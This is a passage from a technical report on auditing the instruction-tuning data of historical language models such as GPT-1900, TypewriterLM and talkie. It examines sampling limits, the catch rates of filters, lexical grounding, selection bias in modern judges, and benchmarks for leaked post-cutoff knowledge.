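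Averaging over a whole response can hide this effect. If one modern word adds 20 bits to a response of 500 bytes, the average rises by only 0.04 bits per byte. For comparison, TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. An inspector should therefore check the most surprising stretch of each response as well as the average.

Surprise can also come from OCR errors, rare subjects and unfamiliar punctuation. Liu corrected for some of these by dividing the historical model's surprise by a modern model's surprise on the same text. On annals compiled after the cutoff, this ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The difference was 34% before Liu converted the annals to the spelling and punctuation of the training corpus, so these conventions alone can shift the result. The correction could also mislead on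 assistant-written pairs, because modern models probably predict assistant prose very well, which would raise the ratio even for a response whose content suited the period.

Checks based on the base model's probabilities can also miss modern material if text from after the cutoff leaked into its training data, because a model trained on text about the New Deal will assign a higher probability to a pair that mentions it. None of Liu's tests of the model revealed the post-cutoff text that the corpus audit had found.

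Modern moral framing written in old vocabulary may cause little surprise of any kind. An inspector can look for it by writing two versions of a response that differ only in their advice and comparing the probabilities the base model assigns them. Suppose the base model strongly favours "the decision belongs to her husband" over "the decision belongs to the woman herself", while nearly every pair in the dataset takes the second view. This would suggest that the dataset departs from the corpus, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because small changes of wording also affect the probabilities.

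### How much a random sample can rule out

Whatever the method, somebody eventually has to read pairs, and usually only a sample of them. If a fraction *p* of the pairs has some fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pairs contain no examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

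| Pairs read, with no faults found | Highest rate still possible | Faulty pairs this allows in a set of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

Reading 300 pairs is a reasonable day or two of work, but if none of the 300 is faulty, a set of 50,000 could still contain about 500 faulty pairs. The sample might also miss a small group of influential examples. If the set contained 13 refusals, the same number as *LIMA*'s, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 7.5% of the time.

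The limits in the table hold only if readers notice every fault in the pairs they read. If they notice only a fraction *s* of the faults, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*ns*). Readers who notice half of the faults and report none in 300 pairs have ruled out only rates above 2%, or 1,000 pairs in 50,000. *s* may be close to 1 for mentions of later inventions, but nobody has measured it for moral framing in this kind of data.

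Moral framing also appears mainly in pairs about certain subjects. If 2% of a dataset concerns women's employment, a random sample of 300 will contain about six such pairs. Even if all six seem right for the period, up to 39% of the pairs on that subject could have a modern framing. An inspector who cares about a subject should therefore draw a separate random sample of the pairs about it.

Liu checked 150 books, choosing 90 of them from the parts of the corpus where mistakes were most likely. One book was probably misdated and another was doubtful, so Liu added a rule that catches both. This was a good way to improve the filter but, as Liu notes, it does not give an estimate of the error rate in the final corpus. Estimating that rate would require a new random sample, drawn after the last change to the rules.

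### What inspections of released datasets have found

Hla found that early GPT-1900 pairs were built around predictions of the future. A word check could easily miss this, because a pair might ask what travel will be like in a hundred years and answer with flying machines, all in words that readers in 1899 knew. The model would learn that users ask it for predictions, and perhaps which predictions to make.

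A later version of the dataset is the only one discussed here whose description mentions filtering for moral content. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, its 32,489 pairs exclude "strong opinions, political positions, and period-inappropriate moral judgments". The description does not explain how Hla identified these or how many remain. Its wording could also describe two nearly opposite filters. "Period-inappropriate" literally means judgments that do not belong in 1900, but the label "safe" suggests judgments from 1900 that would offend people today.

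Removing strong opinions leaves pairs in which the speaker rarely takes sides. That may do little harm to the physics models for which Hla made this version, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who asked one of them about votes for women.

TypewriterLM's smaller instruction set, History-LIMA, had the most thorough human review. Luo and colleagues kept it to about 1,000 examples partly so that people could examine it in detail. Annotators checked for historical coherence and leaked knowledge in the instructions written by Claude Opus. The team does not report how many annotators took part, how often they agreed or how many instructions they rejected, so the review gives no error rate. Its stated aims did not include checking moral framing.

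The larger set, History-SelfInstruct, has 287,860 pairs, too many to inspect the same way. A modern judge filtered them for coherence, and the team describes no human review. Even if a random sample of 300 contained no faulty pairs, the full set could still contain almost 2,900. TypewriterLM's untraced answer about the International Labour Organization came from the version tuned on this set. Searching the set's responses for the organization's name might show whether the model learned the fact through tuning.

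The ChronoGPT team also released its instruction data, about 425,000 pairs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* doesn't report that anyone read a sample of them. For validation, it relies on testing whether the finished models can name later presidents and events. The closest thing to a published error rate is the 11.7% rate of style drift that the students reported in their replication of Mr. Chatterbox.

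For comparison, Kocur reports that later text remaining from one source makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the Polish pretraining corpus. The lower figure counts only documents that are certainly late, and the higher also includes every doubtful case. No builder seems to have published a similar range for an instruction dataset.

### What an audit of moral framing would need

No published audit appears to have coded the instruction data of a historical language model for moral framing. Claims about how much moral framing these datasets contain are therefore inferences from how builders made the data and how modern assistants usually write.

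Historians are the obvious people to do the coding, but broad questions don't work well. The experts who judged single answers for *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* agreed only moderately. They rated no genuine passages, so it is unknown how often they would have called one anachronistic. Comparisons between answers are easier to interpret but still hard to make. Underwood and colleagues had six readers choose the better of two answers to 90 questions, with two readers for each question. The readers agreed 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team had deliberately included many close calls, so agreement on an ordinary sample might be higher.

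A coding sheet can replace the broad question with several narrow ones that readers can answer from the text. For advice on family life or work, it might include the following questions.

| Item | What the reader records |
|---|---|
| Advice | What the answer recommends, or that it recommends nothing |
| Authority | Who has the final say, such as the person asking, a husband, a parent, an employer or the church |
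| Reasons | Whether the answer appeals to duty, scripture, health, reputation, feelings, rights or something else |
| Stance | Whether it takes a side, balances several views or declines to answer |
| Cautions | Any warning or referral to an expert that the question did not ask for |
| Omissions | Common advice of the period that the answer leaves out |

The last item needs a list of common advice, which historians would have to compile from books of the period before seeing any of the pairs.

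Readers should see the assistant's responses mixed with real answers from before the cutoff, on the same subjects and from similar kinds of books, with nothing to identify the source. Style will still reveal the source of some answers. To address this, one group could summarise each answer's advice and reasons in plain language, and another could code the summaries. The summaries would lose the tone of the answers, so the audit would have to measure it separately.

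The result would be a difference in rates. If 30% of real answers about women's employment left the decision to the woman, compared with 40% of the assistant's, an audit would need about 360 answers from each source on that subject alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The assistant's answers are easy to collect, but finding 360 suitable answers in old books may be hard because the books contain so few exchanges of this kind.

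## How much survives aggressive filtering?

When builders filter an instruction dataset by dropping pairs that contain modern material, how much of that material remains depends mainly on what the filter targets. Most published filters target facts from after the model's period, and they probably catch most of them. Hla's "safe" filter for GPT-1900 also targets moral judgments. TypewriterLM's builders went furthest, by allowing a response to use only words from an old passage. Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 pairs, and a modern judge chose among the answers.

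The invented answer about women's employment is a useful test case for these filters.

### ChronoGPT: removing knowledge from after 1999

The ChronoGPT finance models have yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. For their instruction data, the team combined exercises from a textbook on building language models, tasks GPT-3 generated, and Tulu 3, a large mixture of conversations from the Allen Institute for AI. They dropped computer code and non-English text, then had GPT-4.1 classify each conversation.

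*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* includes the prompt, under which GPT-4.1 had to flag any direct or indirect reference to something "created, discovered, or publicly introduced after 1999", as well as subjects that existed earlier but became important only afterwards. This second rule is a rare attempt to catch hindsight. With a 1900 cutoff, it should remove a question about Mendel's peas.

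The team designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little. They told GPT-4.1 to flag low-quality conversations and any doubtful case, and they kept a pair only if GPT-4.1 called it clean with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The filter left 1,097 textbook exercises, 67,136 GPT-3 tasks and 356,886 conversations from Tulu 3. The team does not report how many pairs GPT-4.1 rejected, so the removal rate is unknown.

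An adapted version of the filter would almost certainly let through the answer about women's employment, because the answer names no later event, product or term and its subject was already important in 1900.

The filter also differs from the team's own definition of leakage, which depends on the date of a text, because GPT-4.1 judged the date of the knowledge in it. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so none of its 67,136 tasks dates from before 2000, however old the subject matter.

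This distinction matters for the team's interpretation of one result. They tuned every ChronoGPT model, including the one with a 2024 cutoff, on the same filtered pairs. After tuning, models with different cutoffs performed more alike at predicting stock returns than in the team's previous study. The team suggests that tuning pulled all the models toward "linguistic patterns from a single, static historical era", which they take to be the period before 1999. If so, the era was more likely the 2020s, at least for the GPT-3 tasks, because the filter selected old topics but left GPT-3's prose unchanged.

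### Removing facts that could become outdated

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* used a looser test for its models, which have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. gpt-5-nano removed training examples that contained "time-sensitive facts", meaning facts that could become outdated or incorrect. The table gives the number of examples before and after filtering. Very long examples and text in other languages were also removed, but the paper does not say whether the counts reflect those removals.

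| Type of training data | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (Evol CodeAlpaca) | 106,790 | 100,114 | 6.3% |
| Coding tasks (PersonaHub) | 34,943 | 34,748 | 0.6% |
| School mathematics | 50,000 | 49,772 | 0.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 64,191 | 63,910 | 0.4% |
| Following precise instructions (PersonaHub) | 29,827 | 25,293 | 15.2% |
| Following precise instructions (Argilla) | 456,304 | 386,584 | 15.3% |
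| Total | 742,055 | 660,421 | 11.0% |

The low removal rates for mathematics make sense because an equation rarely depends on the year. However, a fact can be permanently true and still come from after the cutoff. The prompt includes "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, on the grounds that this fact about software will not change. React 18 came out in 2022, nine years after the earliest model's cutoff. Another example to keep mentions AWS Lambda, a computing service that Amazon launched in 2014.

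The prompt does not mention a cutoff, so gpt-5-nano could not identify facts that were too late for the 2013 model but acceptable for the 2024 one. This probably did little harm to the team's main experiment, which used the models to turn financial news into numbers for predicting returns, because a stray fact about web software is unlikely to improve those predictions.

The same prompt would be a poor choice for a historical language model. The following sentences are invented, and the verdicts are inferred from the prompt's categories.

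| Sentence in a pair for a model with a 1900 cutoff | Likely verdict | Category in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Calvin Coolidge is President of the United States." | Remove | Current holder of an office |
| "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in June 1919." | Remove | Dated event |
| "Penicillin kills many kinds of bacteria." | Keep | Scientific fact that does not change |
| "A father should reason with his son and never strike him." | Keep | Generic advice |

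The sentence about penicillin would spoil any test of whether the model could arrive at later discoveries on its own. The sentence about fathers is a problem for anyone studying values. Kelly's team put "generic advice or best practices" on the list of things to keep, so the answer about women's employment would also pass. Advice is where an assistant's moral framing is most likely to appear.

### Which opinions did GPT-1900's "safe" filter remove?

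Hla relied on keyword filters to keep later science out of GPT-1900. The pretraining filter had three tiers and targeted post-1900 physics. Keywords need care even in physics, because "quantum" and "relativity" both had other meanings before 1900.

*GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a "safe" version of the instruction data with 32,489 pairs. If Hla drew them from the full set of about 53,000, the filter for strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate" moral judgments removed about 39%, a much larger share than Kelly's team removed.

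The effect on moral content depends on which of the two possible meanings of "period-inappropriate" Hla intended. Suppose that the dataset contains three kinds of answer to "Should a wife obey her husband?":

- "She should, for a household cannot have two masters."
- "She should not, for neither has any right to command the other."
- "Much depends upon the temper of the parties, and opinions differ."

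The noncommittal answer survives all three filters. A filter for judgments foreign to 1900 would be more likely to remove the answer that rejects obedience, while a filter for judgments that offend people today would remove the one that demands it. The rule against strong opinions could remove both.

Filtering can change a dataset considerably. Suppose that 40% of the answers favour obedience, 20% reject it and 40% are noncommittal. If the filter removes 90% of the answers that take a side and 10% of the others, noncommittal answers make up 86% of what remains. Even if every remaining answer were a genuine quotation from the 1890s, the model would still learn to avoid taking sides, as a modern assistant often does.

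What counts as an opinion also depends on the judge's era. In 1900 many British readers would have considered the duty to keep the Sabbath settled, but a modern judge would probably label it a religious opinion. Conversely, child labour in cotton mills was politically disputed in parts of the United States in 1900, but a modern judge might not notice that a sentence opposing it expresses an opinion. A filter that relies on such a judge will remove more of the period's shared assumptions than of ours.

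It is unclear whether this happened to GPT-1900's data. A judge might say the answer about women's employment takes a political position, because it recommends equal wages, or might see no strong opinion in it, because it presents the choice between home and work so evenly.

### How much different catch rates leave behind

The effect of a filter depends on how many contaminated pairs it catches and how many clean ones it drops by mistake. Suppose that a share *c* of the pairs contains modern material, and that the filter catches a fraction *r* of these and wrongly drops a fraction *f* of the clean pairs. The contaminated share of what remains is

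$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-f)}$$

If 10,000 of a set's 50,000 pairs are contaminated and a filter wrongly drops 10% of the clean pairs, 36,000 clean pairs remain. The number of contaminated pairs that remain varies widely, depending on how many the filter catches. The rates in this example are invented, since no builder has published measured ones for a historical instruction set.

| Contaminated pairs caught | Contaminated pairs left | Contaminated share of the remaining set |
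|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 12.2% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 18.2% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 20.0% |

A catch rate of 95% is plausible for named inventions and dated events, especially with a filter as cautious as ChronoGPT's. A judge can miss a modern tone or moral framing much more easily, so the catch rate for those might be closer to 20%. At that rate, the builder discards 4,000 good pairs and reduces the contaminated share by less than two percentage points. If the catch rate is only 10%, it equals the rate at which the filter drops clean pairs, so the contaminated share does not change.

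A filter could remove 95% of a set's later facts but only 20% of its modern framing. A model trained on the filtered set would then do well on a test for leaked knowledge of later presidents and events. That result would be correct about facts but would give no reason to trust the model's opinions.

Repeated filtering makes up poorly for a low catch rate. Each pass multiplies the odds that a remaining pair is contaminated by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). With a catch rate of 95%, one pass divides the odds by 18. With a catch rate of 20%, the builder would need 25 passes to achieve the same reduction, and only about 2,900 of the 40,000 clean pairs would survive. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes each pass makes independent errors, and a judge rerun with the same prompt will mostly miss the same pairs.

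The remaining pairs also differ in how they affect training. Five hundred pairs with later facts might mention 500 unrelated things, each seen once, while 8,000 pairs with a modern framing are more likely to resemble one another. The tuning run for GPT-1900's safe version took only 44 steps, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. If it went through the data once, each step averaged over about 740 pairs. A single fact would have slightly influenced one step, but a habit shared by many pairs would have pushed the model in the same direction at every step.

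### Allowing only the words of an old passage

Instead of filtering out bad content, Luo and colleagues restricted the words that TypewriterLM's training answers could contain. Under lexical grounding, they accept a response *y* based on a source passage *p* only if

$$w \in D\big(V(p) \cup A\big) \quad \text{for every word } w \text{ in } y$$

Here *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage, and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the", "thou", auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and pronouns. *D* adds the changed word endings and OCR repairs that the checking program allows. Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. The program discards every response that breaks the rule.

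To illustrate what this rules out, suppose a household manual from the 1880s contains the sentence "The wife who is obliged to seek employment should not neglect the children, for the duties of home come before all others, and the husband has a right to expect them done."

| Possible response | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The duties of home come before all others." | Accepted | The passage contains the whole sentence |
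| "The wife should prioritize the children." | Rejected | "Prioritize" is not in the passage |
| "The wife should balance home and career." | Rejected | "Balance" and "career" are not in the passage, although both are old words |
| "The wife has a right to seek employment." | Accepted | The passage contains every word, though it does not make this claim |

The rule is much stricter than a dictionary check. It rejects "career", which any pre-1900 word list would permit, and it would reject "tapestry" and "camaraderie" unless the passage contained them. It protects strongly against facts that need a name, since a response cannot mention penicillin without the word. It also blocks most of the answer about women's employment, unless the writer finds a passage with words such as "independence", "purpose" and "respect".

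But the rule applies to single words, so it does not protect the meaning of the passage. The accepted sentence about a wife's right to employment reverses the writer's priorities by rearranging the writer's words. A sentence with the word "not" removed would also pass. Limiting a writer to 500 words instead of a 32,000-word vocabulary reduces the maximum information per word from 15 bits to 9, which still leaves plenty of room to express a different opinion.

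Whether this happened in TypewriterLM's data depends on how closely the responses follow the passages. Luo and colleagues say the responses come directly from historical documents, and the replies from parliamentary debates are word-for-word copies. However, the other responses had to pass a check after generation, and the function words are there to allow "fluent composition", which suggests that some of the responses are new arrangements of old words. Luo and colleagues do not say what program or model arranged the words.

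*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a finance project, uses the same rule and shows the method more clearly. It describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and an instruction set for each, called DatedInstruct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a modern model, turned web pages from each year into questions and answers. Both the question and the answer could use only words from the page and a list of function words, and a script discarded pairs that broke this rule. About 60,000 pairs per year remained.

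Yan and colleagues conclude that these pairs "contain no information beyond the source document". That is a reasonable summary for names and numbers, but the rule alone doesn't guarantee it, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose which statements to use and how to combine the words, and the script couldn't check whether a sentence meant the same as the original.

### History-LIMA and History-SelfInstruct

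Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's smaller set, History-LIMA, by producing the responses before the instructions. They produced candidate responses under the word rule, had a modern judge rank them by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and kept the 1,000 best. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each response.

The larger set, History-SelfInstruct, uses the first 1,000 pairs as examples. Luo and colleagues trained the TypewriterLM base model to read an answer and write a question for it, as Claude had done. They applied the trained model to a large collection of grounded responses. A modern judge then removed pairs whose question and answer did not fit together, which left 287,860 pairs.

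This reduces Claude's direct contribution to 1,000 questions. A model with a 1913 cutoff wrote the rest, so their vocabulary should suit the period better. But that model learned from Claude's examples what kind of question to ask about an old passage, and it wrote about 288 questions for each example it had seen.

A question written by Claude can pass the human review for coherence and leaked knowledge and still change what the model learns from the answer. For the household manual, Claude could ask "What are the duties of a wife?" or "What is the customary view of a wife's duties?" Both questions suit 1913. The first teaches the model to state the duties as its own advice, while the second teaches it to report them as other people's views, so a user who later asks for advice might get a different answer. No one has published a count of how often Claude's questions attribute the opinion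 to other people in this way.

### What lexical grounding costs

A model that learns only from old passages might answer modern users less well. Luo and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. They first removed prompts that required knowledge from after 1913. GPT-4o-mini then compared answers from TypewriterLM with those from GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote with no limit on its wording.

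The two tuned versions of TypewriterLM won 46.5% and 42.0% of the comparisons, on 376 prompts. Another version of the paper gives 43.4% and 45.1%, on 388 prompts. In both sets of results, TypewriterLM lost somewhat more often than it won. With so few prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by two or three percentage points, so these results can't establish which instruction set is better.

Grounding may have hurt TypewriterLM more than the win rates suggest, because the model should have had an advantage. It has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, and its base model did better on school science questions, with 43.3% correct on the easier set against 36.7%. But GPT-4o-mini is a modern assistant, and it may have favored GPT-1900's answers because they sounded more like its own. Part of the measured loss could then come from the lack of a modern style, which grounding is meant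 to keep out. Separating these effects would require tuning the same base model once on grounded pairs and once on freely written ones, and having people compare the results.

IFEval avoids the problem of the judge's taste because a program can check whether a response meets each prompt's requirements, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. Luo and colleagues compared the models on 263 prompts that suited the period, and describe TypewriterLM's scores as competitive with those of GPT-1900 and talkie, which both learned from modern assistants. If two models gave different results on a fifth of these prompts, a gap of less than about five percentage points would not be statistically significant. TypewriterLM's scores could therefore be called competitive even if its training method made it modestly worse at following instructions.

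Yan and colleagues found a gain instead of a loss when they tried their grounded data on other teams' finance models. They tuned the base versions of ChronoGPT and of PIT, the 4-billion-parameter model from Kelly's team, on DatedInstruct, and compared their average scores on seven tests, including IFEval, with those of the versions each team had released after tuning on its own filtered data.

| Base model, 2024 cutoff | Instruction data | IFEval | Average |
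|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | The team's own | 18.7% | 35.6% |
| ChronoGPT | DatedInstruct | 21.6% | 36.8% |
| PIT | The team's own | 19.2% | 40.3% |
| PIT | DatedInstruct | 30.1% | 44.0% |

Unlike the TypewriterLM test, this comparison keeps the base model the same. It shows that tuning on about 60,000 grounded pairs can give better results on these tests than tuning on ChronoGPT's 425,000 filtered ones. But the tuning method changed along with the data. Yan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pretraining text and went through the pairs three times, while Kelly's team used low-rank adapters. The gain was uneven, and both models did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

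The result may not hold for models with much earlier cutoffs. Web pages from 2013 to 2024 contain many lists, instructions and replies to strangers, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro had suitable words and formats to work with. Yan and colleagues also reserved a share of their data for pages that would teach format. Old books contain less of this material. A historical model trained under the same rule could lose more, particularly on requests that no one in 1913 would have expected a book to answer.

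### What a modern judge selects

Both projects deliberately selected which old texts became training data. For DatedInstruct, Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored each web page from 1 to 10. Yan and colleagues told it to consider "information density, clarity, coherence, factual content, educational value" and whether the page could support good training examples. For the pages that would teach format, they first used a classifier trained to recognise 300,000 modern examples of instruction-following. They kept the million pages that most resembled those examples, then used Qwen3-4B's scores to select the final 50,000.

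For models of the 2010s, aggressive filtering mostly removes advertisements and broken pages. Applied to a library of 1913, it would probably favour manuals and encyclopedias over sermons, polemics and family letters. Every passage would be authentic, but the collection would resemble the kind of writing considered useful in a modern assistant.

Selection can also change the balance of opinions. Suppose that 30% of the candidate passages about marriage say that a wife should obey her husband. The judge keeps 30% of these and 60% of the rest, perhaps because it finds the former less useful on their own. The view's share of the selected passages is then

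$$v' = \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.09}{0.51} \approx 18\%$$

No modern words have entered the data, and checking each passage against its source would reveal no errors. A second round of selection with the same preferences would reduce the share to about 10%.

Even a weak preference in the judge can have a large effect if the builder keeps only the highest-ranked candidates. Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve, and passages in favour of obedience score half a standard deviation lower on average. If the builder keeps the better half of the candidates, their share falls from 30% to about 22%. If the builder keeps only the top 1%, it falls to just under 10%. A builder who keeps only the best examples therefore gives the judge's preference more influence than one who only discards the worst.

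Luo and colleagues used such a ranking for History-LIMA. They asked the judge about quality and usability, not morals, so the ranking may not have favored any opinion. But a passage that appeals to scripture, or takes a servant's place in the household for granted, could seem less usable on its own to a modern reader, and a judge might mark it down for that reason. The size of any shift in views depends on how many candidates the judge rejected and which views those candidates expressed, and Luo and colleagues report neither.

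## How can one tell what a model learned from its instruction data?

Suppose a historical language model with a 1913 cutoff correctly answers a question about a 1919 event. It may have learned the fact from its instruction data. It may instead have learned it from a misdated volume in the pretraining corpus, in which case tuning only made the fact easier to express. Or it may have learned nothing about the event and guessed correctly from the wording of the question. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They have some such evidence for facts from after the cutoff, but almost none for moral framing.

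### The History-EVENT benchmark

The most detailed evidence about models' factual knowledge comes from History-EVENT, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues built to test TypewriterLM and other historical models. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025. For each event, they measured the probability a model assigns to a description of it and tested whether the model can explain the event when asked.

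Luo and colleagues calculate the surprise score from the bits per byte of each event's description and year, which follow a short question asking what the model thinks about the event. They divide the average for events after the model's cutoff by the average for events before it. A ratio above 1 means that the text about later events is, on average, harder for the model to predict.

The recall test uses only the 1,744 events that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly, after Luo and colleagues dropped 196 whose descriptions contained a year. Gemini also graded the historical models' answers, using the correct year and its own earlier answer as references. The strict standard requires the right year and at least one correct detail missing from the description, while the relaxed standard requires only the detail. A passing answer counts as knowledge if the event happened before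 the cutoff and as a leak if it happened later.

Choosing events that a modern model knows well may help to detect tuning contamination, since a modern assistant is most likely to inadvertently mention the events it knows best. This choice is less helpful for detecting an obscure fact from a misdated periodical. The benchmark also covers only events, so a model could pass even if its instruction data had taught it that smoking causes lung cancer.

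### Talkie before and after tuning

The table gives the relaxed scores. The numbers of leaked events are worked out from the published percentages, which are rounded.

| Model | Who wrote the training answers | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | Not tuned | 8.8% | 0.3% (3 of 1,025) |
| talkie, tuned | Authors of old reference books, then talkie itself | 53.3% | 0.9% (9 of 1,025) |
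| TypewriterLM, base | Not tuned | 6.1% | 0.4% (5 of 1,168) |
| TypewriterLM, History-LIMA | Authors of old texts | 20.5% | 0.3% (3 or 4 of 1,168) |
| TypewriterLM, History-SelfInstruct | Authors of old texts | 20.3% | 0.6% (7 of 1,168) |
| GPT-1900, tuned | A modern model | 13.5% | 0.2% (2 or 3 of 1,246) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | 1.2% | 0.1% (1 of 1,252) |

After tuning, the number of later events talkie recalled rose from three to nine. This doesn't show that Claude, which judged talkie's answers and chatted with it during training, passed on modern history, because easier recall can account for the whole increase. Talkie's recall of earlier events rose sixfold, from about 63 events to 383. If tuning had made leaked facts easier to express to the same degree, talkie would have recalled about 18 later events, twice as many as it did.

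The increase from three events to nine might be due to chance. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the nine include the original three, which the published percentages do not show. If they do, the model gained six events and lost none, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the two groups do not overlap at all, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

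TypewriterLM is a useful comparison because its training answers came from old texts under lexical grounding. Its relaxed recall of earlier events more than tripled with either instruction set, although History-LIMA has only about 1,000 examples. Tuning can therefore greatly raise recall even when no modern assistant writes the answers. Recall of later events barely changed. Luo and colleagues point out that some of TypewriterLM's correct answers about earlier events could still come from modern accounts that leaked into its corpus.

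Tests of talkie on *Chronologic*, the benchmark for the years 1831 to 1930, also suggest that tuning mainly changed how well the model expressed what it already knew. Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that talkie assigned to right and wrong answers. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base model favoured the right answer 44.0% of the time and the tuned model only 25.1%. When talkie wrote its own answers, tuning raised its score on such questions slightly, from 20.3 to 22.6, and its score for writing new passages and dialogue from 12.6 to 32.9. If tuning had added knowledge, the probability scores should have risen too. However, part of their fall may be due to style, because a tuned model may assign a lower probability to a correct answer that is not in the style of its training pairs.

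GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model wrote, so it had far more opportunity to pick up later facts, but it recalled only two or three later events. This is encouraging but weak evidence that assistant-written pairs are safe. GPT-1900 is much smaller than talkie and recalled only 13.5% of earlier events, so it might be unable to repeat many of the later facts it had learned. Luo and colleagues report no recall scores for its base model, so there is no way to tell whether even those few later events came from tuning.

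### Correct guesses can look like leaks

The relaxed standard also gives credit for good guesses. A model that had never encountered the International Labour Organization could infer from the name that it dealt with wages and working hours. A base model might respond with another question and get no credit. Tuning makes a model attempt an answer every time, so its score on later events could rise without any leak. Talkie had no passes for later events under the strict standard, so its nine relaxed passes presumably lacked the correct year. Those passes could reflect vague knowledge or lucky guesses.

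*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how well language models can guess economic outcomes. Given only the date, the models had to say whether United States economic growth had been above or below 2% in each of 100 quarters. The paper scored their answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing should give 0.5. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes it could not have known.

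Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to assumptions about dates and eras. They therefore recommend comparing a suspect model's score with that of a model that cannot know the answers to the same questions, rather than with chance. Talkie could be compared with TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 17 years earlier. Both models have already answered the same 1,744 questions, so Luo and colleagues could compare them on events after 1930 without collecting new answers. TypewriterLM is weaker and probably guesses less well, but its score would give a rough lower estimate of how many questions talkie could pass by guessing.

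### Surprise scores before and after tuning

If tuning had taught a model about many later events, those events should have become less surprising relative to earlier ones, and the ratio should have fallen. It did not fall for any of the three models that Luo and colleagues tested both before and after tuning.

| Model | Surprise at earlier events | Surprise at later events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
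| talkie, base | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| talkie, tuned | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1.541 | 2.186 | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, History-SelfInstruct | 1.227 | 1.616 | 1.32 |
| TypewriterLM, History-LIMA | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |

These ratios rule out only large-scale learning, because a handful of imported facts would barely change them. If tuning had taught talkie 1% of later events so well that its surprise at them was no higher than at earlier ones, its average surprise at later events would fall by only about 0.005, and the ratio would change by no more than 0.005. Talkie would have to learn about 12% of later events to lower the ratio by 0.05.

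After tuning, talkie's surprise rose by about 16% for both earlier and later events, but this rise does not measure modern influence either. The answers in both History-LIMA and History-SelfInstruct contain only old words, yet TypewriterLM's surprise rose by almost 60% after tuning on History-LIMA and hardly changed after tuning on History-SelfInstruct. The size of the change probably depends more on the training settings, since TypewriterLM went through History-LIMA 15 times and History-SelfInstruct only once.

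Even the base models' ratios are hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modern model, has the same ratio as the tuned talkie, 1.42, but only 38 of the events came after its 2023 cutoff. The models differ more clearly in their scores for each decade, which rose around the cutoffs for the historical models but stayed fairly flat for Llama. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, steepest in the 1950s and 1960s, on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature.

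Surprise scores are more informative when researchers change one part of the training data and hold the rest fixed. Liu did this with small Classical Chinese models. One had an intended cutoff of 1840, and another was also trained on court records and other books from later years, which added 2.7% to its training text. Liu measured both models' surprise scores on histories that were in neither training set. For events before the 1820s, the scores differed by at most 2% in every decade. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, the model trained without them had higher surprise scores, by 7% at first and by 10% to 20% from the 1840s on.

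A packing error had dropped the court records for 1821 to 1861 from an earlier version of the larger corpus. The model trained on that version had surprise scores 5% to 10% higher for events from the 1820s to the 1850s, but not for events from other decades. Liu could therefore link a change in the model to particular documents. Someone building an instruction set could do the same by tuning a base model with and without a suspect group of pairs.

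### Tracing individual leaks

Most of the leaks researchers have examined seem to come from pretraining. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering of the corpus but do not name a source document. The mistakes in the answer fit their explanation. Talkie gave Roosevelt's time in office as "from 1933 to 1937" and dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, two years late. Claude would almost certainly have given both dates correctly. The end date of 1937 might come from something printed during Roosevelt's first term, although a small model can also garble facts learned from accurate text.

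Luo and colleagues looked for the sources of three of TypewriterLM's answers.

| Subject | TypewriterLM's answer | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
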